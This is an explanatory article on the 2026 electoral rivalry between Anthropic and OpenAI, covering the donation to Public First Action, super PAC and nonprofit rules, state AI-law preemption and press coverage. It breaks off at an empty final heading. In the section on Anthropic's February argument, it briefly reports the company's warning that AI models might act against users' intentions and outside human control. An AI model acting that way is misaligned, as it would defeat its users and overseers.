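# The Anthropic–OpenAI rivalry in US electoral politics from February 2026

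## The two companies, US campaign money and the dispute over state AI laws

On 12 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for safeguards on artificial intelligence. An opposing political committee, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Greg Brockman, the president of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, was one of the committee's founding backers, and much of the press reported Anthropic's donation as part of a political war between the two companies.

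### Anthropic and OpenAI

Seven former employees of OpenAI, the older company and the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021. They included Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now its president. Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that Dario Amodei left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. The San Francisco news site Mission Local gives a harsher account, in which the seven thought AI development had become heedless and irresponsible under OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Both accounts describe a disagreement about how to build AI, which began five years before the campaign money arrived.

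By early 2026 the two companies were also competing for investors, which offered a possible commercial explanation for either company's politics that February. OpenAI was preparing to go public in the last quarter of the year, and its executives worried that Anthropic would do so first, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first*. Anthropic had told its financial partners that it was open to a listing by the end of 2026. Oreskovic's *Start your engines* (2026) put OpenAI's valuation at $500 billion and cited an HSBC projection that the company would spend $207 billion more than it earned by 2030. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion in what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the largest initial public offering in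 history.

### What a super PAC may do

Under US law, a person may give a federal candidate only a few thousand dollars per election, and a corporation may give nothing. A super PAC can accept unlimited amounts from both because it spends the money independently of the candidate. The Congressional Research Service, in *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, traces these committees to *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the January 2010 ruling in which the Supreme Court permitted unlimited corporate and union spending on elections, and to a follow-up case, *SpeechNow*. The legal theory is that independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate the way a gift might.

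A super PAC may accept unlimited contributions from individuals, corporations, labor unions and other political committees. It may not accept contributions from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations, according to *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers campaign finance law. The committee spends the money on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Other filers* defines an independent expenditure as paying for a message that "expressly advocates the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate" without coordinating with any candidate or party.

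If a software executive gives money to a super PAC, the committee must disclose the executive's name if the gifts total more than $200 in a calendar year, as it must for any donor, according to the law firm Wiley's 2010 newsletter *FEC Permits Unlimited Contributions to Independent Expenditure-Only PACs*. The committee can spend the money on a television advertisement urging people to vote against a member of Congress, but it cannot give the money to the member's opponent or ask the opponent's staff what the advertisement should say. It can also give the money to a second super PAC, which must then report where the money came from.

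Campaign filings let anyone with enough time trace an executive's donation to the advertisements it helps fund. Using filings that covered January 2025 to June 2026, Mission Local found that Brockman and his wife Anna had given a combined $50 million to two super PAC networks, Leading the Future and the pro-Trump MAGA Inc., and that Leading the Future had spent through an affiliate called Think Big. Committees file their donor lists on a schedule, so voters may see an advertisement some weeks before they can find out who paid for it.

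The FEC has also loosened the rules separating super PACs from campaigns. It now lets candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid canvassing and on text messages that ask for donations. The Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) criticizes both decisions; the center favors stricter rules.

### What a 501(c)(4) may do

Public First Action, which received Anthropic's money, is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit "social welfare" organization named after a section of the tax code. The statute requires such a group to operate exclusively for social welfare, but the IRS, the federal tax agency, interprets "exclusively" as "primarily". Lobbying for legislation counts as social welfare if it bears on the group's purpose, so a 501(c)(4) may do little besides lobby. Campaigning for or against candidates does not count, but the group may do some "so long as that is not its primary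 activity", though it may owe tax on the money. According to Ballotpedia, it may not give directly to a candidate.

The meaning of "primary" is unclear. A Congressional Research Service report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists lists how to measure campaign activity among the open questions about the rule. A group that devotes 45 percent of its budget but most of its staff's hours to elections might pass on one measure and fail on another. In practice, the main-activity rule only loosely limits a group's election work. A well-funded group can still spend millions on a race, provided that it spends more on something else.

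A 501(c)(4) may accept donations of any size from individuals and companies, and it generally does not have to disclose its donors to the public. The trade magazine CIO Insider made this point about Public First in *Anthropic puts $20 million into a super PAC operation* (2026), though the headline wrongly identifies the group as a super PAC.

What happens to a dollar inside such a group depends on what the group does with it:

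- It can pay a lobbyist, or buy an advertisement telling viewers that Congress should leave state AI laws alone. If the advertisement names no candidate, the FEC receives no report of it.
- It can buy an independent expenditure. Once the group's spending of this kind on an election passes $250 in a calendar year, it must report the spending to the FEC, sometimes within 48 or 24 hours. Broadcast advertisements that name a candidate shortly before an election without asking for a vote have their own form, due the day after the total passes $10,000.
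- It can go to a super PAC. The super PAC then reports the nonprofit as its donor, and the public trail usually stops there.

The public can therefore see much of a 501(c)(4)'s election spending but little of its funding. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million only because Anthropic announced it. In a July 2026 statement, the company also said that Public First Action could not use the money to influence any candidate's election, which would limit it to lobbying and public education. Anthropic (2026) gave the same terms for a second $20 million.

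Both camps combine super PACs, which disclose their donors, with nonprofits, which generally don't have to. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) reports that Leading the Future's founders planned a 501(c)(4) arm from the start. Public First Action, a nonprofit, works alongside allied super PACs. Each network can therefore choose, for each gift, how much the donor has to reveal.

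### State laws and the idea of preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so by issuing a rule, if Congress has given the agency that power.

By February 2026 states had passed many AI laws that Congress could preempt, but Congress had passed no general AI law to replace them. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025) summarized state laws on algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes and AI transparency, among other subjects. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force in July 2025 and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. Two state measures directly affected companies like Anthropic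 and OpenAI. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act also sets safety and transparency rules for them.

"Preemption" can take two forms. Congress could write national rules that replace the states' rules, or it could block state rules without writing any of its own. The 2025 attempt was of the second kind. People who support a single national standard may still object strongly to having no standard.

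### The moratorium of 2025

The proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in President Trump's large tax and spending bill. It had already passed the House (The Markup, *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill*, 2025). In the Senate, Republican sponsors rewrote it as a condition on federal money, under which a state that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

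Opponents said far more was at risk. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, argued that the bill held hostage the whole $42 billion federal broadband expansion program, BEAD. Her committee release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, also listed 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents.

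The text of a late compromise, printed in the Congressional Record, helps explain how the two descriptions could coexist. Only a state that accepted some of the new $500 million had to stop enforcing its AI laws. But if that state then broke the terms, an assistant secretary of commerce could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the clause does not limit those funds to the new money. A state could avoid these terms by declining the new money, but one that accepted even a little might have risked losing much more than it accepted.

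Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, had negotiated that compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican who objected to the original. It cut the pause to five years and exempted state laws of general application, such as those on online child safety or people's rights over their own voice and likeness, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition was important because almost any law that affects a company's product burdens someone.

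The deal lasted about a day. Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", that it would have passed easily, and that the other side had backed out a couple of hours earlier. Blackburn answered that the wording had problems. She also argued more broadly for leaving the states alone, saying that the Senate "has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", while the states had protected children and performers. Cruz withdrew the compromise and suggested a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's amendment 2814, which struck the moratorium section from the bill. Blackburn asked for a roll call, and the amendment passed 99 to 1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium.

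This vote took place on 1 July 2025, according to the official actions listed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). The Record prints it under 30 June, the day the sitting began.

The margin probably overstates the opposition to the pause. Cruz himself voted to strike it, after losing his deal and telling colleagues that many of them would prefer not to vote on the matter. If Blackburn had stayed with the compromise, some version of the pause might well have passed that night. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, pointed out that Congress could still return to the idea.

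### The executive order

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained that fifty sets of state rules make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's own borders. The order singles out only one law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

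An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directs federal officials to pursue the same result in several other ways, most of them with a deadline.

| Official | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 |
| Secretary of Commerce | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
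| Secretary of Commerce | Make states with listed laws ineligible for part of their remaining BEAD broadband money, as far as federal law allows | 11 March 2026 |
| Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 |
| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list appears |
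| Two White House advisers | Draft a bill for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

When Anthropic announced its donation, only the first of these deadlines had passed. Nobody outside the government yet knew which laws the Commerce Department would list, but the order gives some hints. It directs the White House advisers to leave alone state laws on child safety, on data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms) and on a state's own use of AI. It names no exception for safety and transparency rules for frontier developers. It also directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely largely on disclosure, so they looked more likely than most state AI laws to be listed.

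Judges might reject the task force's arguments, states might forgo the broadband money, and the two commissions can preempt state laws only as far as existing statutes allow. Trump acknowledged these limits in the order. He presented the steps as a stopgap until a national standard exists and said the administration must work with Congress to get one. Voters were due to elect the whole House and about a third of the Senate on 3 November 2026.

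## How the press reported the donation as a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its donation in a blog post on Thursday, 12 February. It correctly described Public First Action as "a new bipartisan 501(c)(4)" and complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organizations on the other side. It did not name those organizations in that passage. Some reporters named Leading the Future, some named OpenAI, and some used phrases that could mean either.

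### The reports of 12 to 20 February

Bloomberg and CNBC both published before 8 a.m. Washington time. Bloomberg Government presented the donation as a counter to Leading the Future. It mentioned OpenAI further down, saying that the company and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied against state AI safety rules. The key points at the top of CNBC's *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations* covered the gift, Public First Action's plan to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties, and its new advertisements for two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts. They did not mention OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) called Anthropic "an outlier in the industry" and contrasted it with its peers in general.

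Rozen (2026) reported in the Reuters article *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* that two former members of Congress had launched Public First Action to counter Leading the Future. Rozen mentioned OpenAI only as the company Brockman presides over and as one of Andreessen Horowitz's investments. The Guardian's article (2026) has the same headline, but its subheading places Anthropic "in opposition to ChatGPT maker OpenAI", which Rozen had not written.

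According to an excerpt on Political Wire, a site that collects political news, the New York Times reported that the donation "effectively kicks off a new conflict between the rivals" in the midterms. The Times described the opposing super PACs as "backed by OpenAI's leaders and investors" rather than by the company itself. That evening, Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) cited the Times but dropped this distinction, naming Anthropic's opponent as "rival and top political spender OpenAI".

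The news agency AFP followed on Friday with *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026), which called Leading the Future "an OpenAI-backed organization" and named four backers, only one of whom works at OpenAI.

CNN's Gold instead reported, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had told staff in a memo on the day of Anthropic's announcement that the company would not make similar donations. In the version of the story carried by the Egypt Independent, OpenAI is "not yet contributing" to such groups, while in the version carried by the California station KION, it "is not contributing".

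A week later, the press covered a congressional race in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running. Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported $450,000 in spending to support Bores and called the district "the first battleground for rival AI companies". The next day, TechCrunch's *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC* (Bellan, 2026) repeated the figure and credited Bloomberg.

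| Report | Opponent | Term for the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 12 February (via Political Wire) | "super PACs backed by OpenAI's leaders and investors" | "super PAC operation" |
| Bloomberg Government, 12 February | Leading the Future, "billionaire-backed" | "political advocacy group" |
| Reuters (Rozen), 12 February | Leading the Future | "political group" |
| Axios, 12 February | Leading the Future, among other PACs | "bipartisan advocacy group" |
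| Semafor, 12 February | OpenAI | "super PAC" |
| CNN (Gold), same week | OpenAI as "main rival"; Leading the Future as the opposing group | "political group", then "super PAC" |
| AFP (Pigman), 13 February | Leading the Future, "OpenAI-backed" | "competing super PAC" |
| Bloomberg, 19 February | "a super PAC backed by AI billionaires" | "political action committee" |
| TechCrunch (Bellan), 20 February | Leading the Future | "a PAC" |

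### Super PACs, candidates and backers

Semafor, CNN and AFP all wrongly called Public First Action a super PAC. The mistake may have come from shortening the Times's phrase "super PAC operation", which is loosely fair because the nonprofit works alongside allied super PACs. Futurism, a technology news site that relied on the Times report, wrote that Anthropic was funding "a new super PAC", then later said the same group would operate as a "dark money" nonprofit, one with undisclosed donors. Pigman also called it a super PAC and said in the next sentence that its funders could remain anonymous. Both descriptions are contradictory, because super PACs have to name their donors. A reader who trusted the label might search the FEC's records for Public First Action's other donors and wrongly conclude that it had none.

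In the reports from New York, Bloomberg attributed the $450,000 to Public First Action's "Democratic arm", Jobs and Democracy, which is a super PAC. Bellan then shortened this to Public First Action itself, incorrectly calling the group "a PAC backed by a $20 million donation from Anthropic". This wording makes Anthropic's money appear to be paying for the Bores campaign, which Bloomberg's report had not established. Axios avoided the error from the start by describing Public First Action as an advocacy group with ties to two super PACs. By July there were three, and Axios (2026) was also giving the group's legal form.

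Some reports also said the money was for candidates. The headline on Bloomberg's first story said Anthropic was pledging $20 million "to candidates", though the article described a gift to an advocacy group. Rozen wrote that Anthropic would spend the money "to back U.S. political candidates" and attributed this to the company's statement. But in its post, Anthropic listed the purposes as public education, promoting safeguards and keeping America ahead in AI, and the company later said its terms ruled out spending on any candidate's election.

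The most consequential difference is between "OpenAI-backed" and "backed by OpenAI's president". Brockman gave his own money. A personal gift from an executive uses no company money and needs no board approval, but most readers of "OpenAI-backed" will assume that the company paid. Anthropic did give as a company. Calling one group Anthropic-backed and the other OpenAI-backed therefore hides the difference between a corporate gift to a nonprofit and personal and investor money in a super PAC. Semafor's "top political spender OpenAI" is the least defensible wording, because the only sum in its report for that side is the $125 million that the super PAC had raised.

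The $125 million figure for Leading the Future was uncertain, and part of it was probably pledges. AFP attributed the figure to official filings, while Reuters attributed it to a spokesperson for the group. Bloomberg reported that the group claimed to have $70 million on hand and tens of millions more committed. Futurism wrote that the group had publicly disclosed only half of the more than $100 million it had reportedly raised.

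### The case for calling it a war

Despite these errors, reporters had good reasons to see a fight between the two companies. Public First Action's founders created it to oppose Leading the Future, so Anthropic took a side in an existing contest when it gave the group $20 million. Anthropic's complaint about "vast resources" almost certainly referred to Leading the Future, since no other AI group was publicly raising comparable sums.

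Leading the Future may itself have been a response to Anthropic. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made this argument in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Anthropic tentatively supported an amended California safety bill in 2024 and later endorsed other state laws. Without that support, Kovacevich said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." This is one observer's opinion, but it fits Leading the Future's own statements. In June the group told Fortune (2026) that its opponents in New York were "Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds".

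The companies were also quarreling in public that month over advertising. On 4 February Anthropic released four commercials, two of them for the Super Bowl, the country's most expensive advertising slot. Each opened with a single word, such as "betrayal" or "deception", and showed a person asking for advice from an actor playing a chatbot. The actor began to help, then abruptly pitched an unrelated product. The tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." OpenAI was about to start showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users.

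Altman called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest" and wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people". According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026), he also called the company "authoritarian", and OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote: "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." Daniela Amodei said on television that the campaign was not about OpenAI or any company except Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, did not believe this, calling the commercials "obviously a pointed jab". That seems right, as no other big chatbot company was in the news for planning to put ads in its chatbot.

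The quarrel was about revenue. Anthropic sells Claude mainly to businesses and can do without advertising, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing. That difference has no bearing on whether states should regulate AI. But Goldman also reports that an OpenAI employee praised his company's "positive outlook on AI" over Anthropic's "negative one", and that Brockman reposted this with the comment "A fundamental difference in our respective outlooks on AI." This is probably the best evidence that the commercial and political disputes were connected. Brockman had helped launch Leading the Future the previous August, and he made the comment around the time of the game, which was four days before Anthropic's announcement. The outlook he described might explain his donations, which began too early to have been a response to the commercials.

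On 19 February, a week after the announcement, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi gathered technology executives on stage at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *How Modi’s AI handholding moment backfired* (O'Brien, 2026) describes how Modi took the hands of the people beside him and beckoned the whole line to raise their arms in a chain. Altman and Dario Amodei, who stood next to each other, avoided contact for several seconds and then each raised a fist. Altman said afterwards that he was confused when Modi grabbed his hand and "didn't know what was happening". Anthropic declined to comment.

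A video of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei not holding hands at an AI summit in India spread quickly. eNCA's *Summit photo op fails to unite AI startup rivals* quotes an Indian lawmaker who joked that ChatGPT and Claude had "kept it strictly professional". Bloomberg's *Altman-Amodei Hand-Holding Snub Goes Viral at India AI Event* (2026) begins "Once a rival, always a rival." *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the moment to the Super Bowl commercials and to Amodei's years working under Altman.

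The episode is weak evidence about campaign money. It suggests that the two men dislike each other, which people already suspected, though Altman's explanation may be true. It came too late to influence the reports of 12 and 13 February, but it affected later coverage by giving editors a picture for the story.

### People who belong to neither company

Leading the Future's other backers are the hardest to fit into the account of a war between Anthropic and OpenAI. Several reports counted Andreessen Horowitz on OpenAI's side because it has invested in OpenAI. But the venture capital firm holds stakes in many companies and would presumably want light regulation even if it owned none of OpenAI. Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from venture capital, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Investment is also a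 poor guide to loyalty here because the two companies share backers, as the title of *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* suggests.

Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, defended Leading the Future on CNBC in November 2025, three months before Anthropic's gift. He described the enemy as "crazy populists" who might "break all of this".

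The people who run Leading the Future came from politics. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, had worked for the Democratic politicians Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo and was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake, whose largest donors included Andreessen Horowitz, spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California who lost, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a skeptic of cryptocurrency. Fortune (2025) reports that Leading the Future's founders hoped to repeat Fairshake's success. The group therefore owes its origin mainly to Andreessen Horowitz and consultants who had recently seen this kind of spending work, and owes little to OpenAI.

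Much of the money on the other side did not come from Anthropic itself either. The investigative news site Sludge (2026) reported that Public First Action had raised at least $50 million by early April. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that by 30 June the group claimed more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. If so, Anthropic's February gift was less than a quarter of the total, though the group does not have to name its other donors and some may have ties to the company.

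The networks also courted some of the same politicians. In late February Public First Action ran an advertisement promoting Josh Gottheimer, a business-friendly Democratic congressman from New Jersey, and asking voters to urge him to oppose a ban on state rules against AI scams. Leading the Future responded by comparing its rival to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive in prison for fraud. By April, Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, had endorsed Gottheimer too. Sludge reports that Think Big also endorsed Yvette Clarke of New York, who has proposed rules for AI systems used in housing, employment and credit. Her endorsement is hard to explain as part of a fight purely over regulation, since Leading the Future wants less of it. Political groups often endorse incumbents who are likely to win anyway in order to gain goodwill, and that probably explains these endorsements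 better than the rivalry does.

Other spenders fit neither camp. Meta funded its own super PACs in Texas and California. In March, a nonprofit called Innovation Council Action appeared, run by a former Trump adviser. It claimed to have $100 million and had the support of David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. It was created to promote Trump's AI agenda, partly because Republicans did not trust Leading the Future, which also supports Democrats.

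### From "new conflict" to "proxy war"

In the last week of February, Quartz's newsletter opened with the clenched fists in the photograph from India and went on to announce the AI industry's "first true Washington spending war". It described the Gottheimer advertisement as Anthropic's own "seal of approval". It also said OpenAI and Anthropic were "facing off through their super PACs" and "raising enormous sums of campaign cash", although OpenAI had told CNN about ten days earlier that it did not give to such groups.

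Tina Nguyen of The Verge offered an explanation of how this account took hold. She wrote in May, in *Anthropic and OpenAI take their beef to the midterm elections*, that Leading the Future had begun as a fairly typical super PAC, with several rich backers who shared policy goals. Then Meta started its own super PACs, which made Leading the Future seem less representative of the whole industry, and people came to see it as a vehicle for OpenAI. In Nguyen's view, Anthropic's donation "solidified" that perception. If she is right, the February coverage helped create the division it described, and a group with four prominent backers came to be seen as OpenAI's partly because OpenAI's best-known competitor had funded the opposition.

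The New York Times covered the subject again at the end of May. Goddard (2026), in *Powerful AI Super PACs Are Dueling Over the Midterms*, quotes the newspaper's estimate that the two groups had spent nearly $24 million and were promising over $100 million more. Pixel Envy's *Powerful A.I. Super PACs Duel Over U.S. Midterm Elections*, a blog post about the same article, quotes its lasting description of the financial duel as "effectively a proxy war between two of the biggest A.I. companies".

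In a proxy war, two powers fight through others whom they arm or pay. Anthropic had at least paid, although it gave to the nonprofit and restricted how the money could be used. The Times described OpenAI's connection more loosely, writing that Leading the Future was "aligned with" the company. OpenAI answered on 1 June that it had not donated to any super PAC and that any involvement by its staff was personal. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputed this.

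The article also contained the phrase "This Is a War", and the hostility it described was real. Schleifer reported canceled advertising purchases and frightened candidates in *Rival AI Super PACs Clash in Midterm Election Spending War*. One group refused to work with the other even where both nominally supported the same person, and one pressed members of Congress to stay away from its rival. This is evidence of a feud between two political organizations, but much weaker evidence of what Altman or Amodei wanted.

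NPR used the term "proxy war" in a headline on 22 June, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. In the article, Bond and McDaniel quoted the technology critic Molly White, who said the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". They also discussed Meta, Google and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had started a separate super PAC for Bores. NPR later added a line disclosing that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters. WYSU published a version updated on 14 July under the much vaguer headline *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), though the text still used "proxy war".

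Everything-PR, a public relations trade site, observed that donating indirectly had not kept either company's name out of the coverage, and it advised companies to expect this. Politicians also adopted the press's account of a fight between the two companies. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in the June primary, told supporters on election night that he had news for "the two big AI companies" that had taken such an interest in the seat.

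Rogelberg built Fortune's report of 26 June around that speech and wrote that the two companies "had just spent $27 million" on the race. Later in the article, he attributed the money to super PACs. Several that favored Bores spent $19 million, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. NPR's updated figures separate groups linked to Anthropic or OpenAI from other AI and technology groups. The linked groups spent more than $23 million of the total, which was more than $29 million, and Larsen's super PAC spent $3.3 million of the roughly $6 million left over.

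## Anthropic's case for the donation, and whether the money could reach elections

In July, Anthropic said its $20 million donation could not help pay for campaign advertisements, although much of the coverage assumed it would. The company had not mentioned this limit when it announced the donation, and most of that announcement was about AI rather than elections.

### The argument of 12 February

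Anthropic (2026) described the benefits of AI, then its risks. The company said that people already use AI models to automate cyberattacks and might one day use them to make dangerous weapons, and that the models might also act against their users' intentions and outside their control. It also said progress was speeding up, from simple chatbots in 2023 to "agents" that complete complex tasks. As an example, it said it had redesigned a difficult hiring test for software engineers several times because successive AI models kept beating the test.

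Anthropic argued that policy made in the next few years would therefore affect nearly every part of public life, and it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made it. It then announced the gift, followed by its more political reasons. It said that 69 percent of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, that there were "no official guardrails in place", and that no federal framework was in sight. It added that few organized groups were mobilizing people who understood the stakes, while groups on the other side had plenty of money.

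The line about guardrails is fair only as a description of federal law. California already had SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, and New York had the RAISE Act.

The 69 percent figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,562 adults. Anthropic called it recent, but the interviews took place in early April 2025, ten months before the announcement. When Quinnipiac University repeated the question in March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 percent said the government was not doing enough, which would have helped the company's case more.

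The poll is weaker evidence for Anthropic's particular policies. The question was about regulating "the use of AI" in general, so a person worried about deepfakes and a person worried about biological weapons would have given the same answer. In the 2025 survey, only 5 percent of respondents also said that the people and organizations leading AI development represented their interests, while 37 percent said they did not and 54 percent said they didn't know enough to say. Anthropic is one of those organizations, and someone could want more regulation without wanting an AI company to pay for the campaign.

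Anthropic said that Public First Action would work with politicians of any party who shared four priorities:

- Transparency rules that let the public see whether frontier developers are managing risks responsibly.
- A strong federal framework for AI, and opposition to preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards.
- Export controls on AI chips, to keep the United States ahead of authoritarian rivals.
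- Targeted regulation of the most immediate serious dangers, namely biological weapons and cyberattacks made with AI's help.

Anthropic did not oppose preemption outright, then. It would accept the loss of state laws in exchange for a federal law that did more.

### Public First Action

Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future had started three months earlier. Carson also leads Jobs and Democracy, the allied super PAC for Democratic races, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, the one for Republican races, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, a profile in a database of political spending. A third super PAC, Public First, is not affiliated with either party.

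The group increased its fundraising target from $50 million to $75 million after Anthropic's gift. Later in February, Carson told the New York Times that the group had already raised nearly $50 million. In April, a spokesman would not tell the news site Transformer whether that figure covered the nonprofit or the super PACs, or how much of the nonprofit's money could go to elections.

A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic gave nothing more before 30 June. If the group had raised more than $80 million by then, as it claims, other donors had supplied more than $60 million. Anthropic's second $20 million, in July, would have brought the total to more than $100 million and the company's share to a little under 40 percent.

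The February plan to back 30 to 50 candidates had grown by July to 50 to 60 races, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Public First Action also paid for work that involved no candidate. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a campaign to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. The group announced the campaign on 17 July, four days before Anthropic's second gift. A donor who wanted to stay out of elections could have funded a similar campaign.

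### When the limit became public

The limit Anthropic announced on 21 July covered both donations and applied to candidates "for federal, state, or local office". Anthropic explained the second gift by pointing to its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system. The company wanted to make AI policy a more prominent issue and called on "policymakers and candidates" to propose ways of reducing the risks, so it evidently hoped its issue advertising would affect what candidates said.

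Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported the limit in April, about two months after the first gift, and noted that neither the company nor the nonprofit had disclosed it before. A spokesman for the nonprofit confirmed a version of it to CNBC on 9 July.

| Date | Speaker | Limit on Anthropic's money |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Anthropic, in its announcement | None mentioned |
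| April | Anthropic, to Transformer | No influencing "federal elections" |
| 9 July | Public First Action, to CNBC | Educating the public on AI policy only, with no political uses |
| 21 July | Anthropic, in its second announcement | No influencing the election of any federal, state or local candidate |

The April wording covers less than the July wording, which could have mattered from the first day. That day, Public First Action began promoting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, a state office, according to Reuters. A ban on influencing federal elections would have let Anthropic's money pay for an advertisement promoting her, but the July terms would not have.

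The April spokesperson may have been answering a question about federal law and given only the part that applied, or the company may have tightened the terms later. The gift agreement would settle this, but it does not appear to be public.

Transformer's question was about the ban on political contributions from federal contractors. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, listed a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War and a deal to offer Claude across the government for $1. A super PAC therefore could not lawfully have taken money from Anthropic while the company held such contracts. If a nonprofit had passed Anthropic's donation on to a super PAC, the company might have been accused of evading the ban. That risk was a good reason to restrict the gift from the start, which makes the company's account more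 believable but also makes the restriction weak evidence of any principled wish to stay out of elections.

Transformer argued that the earlier silence had helped Public First Action. Politicians and donors thought a very rich company was paying for campaigns and might pay for many more, so the group looked like a match for Leading the Future. This seems right, and Anthropic could have corrected the early reports with one sentence. Transformer also worried that the group might turn out to be a "paper tiger", but that worry did not last. The group's super PACs had spent $3.48 million on elections when Transformer wrote that, and more than $26 million by the start of December.

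The original impression persisted in some accounts. In late September, the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) included Anthropic among donors who had together given over $180 million "in an open effort to elect candidates" favorable to them. Under the company's stated terms, that description does not fit its $40 million. A month later, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reported both the restriction and Amodei's personal donation, which had no such limit.

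### How a restricted gift can still help elections

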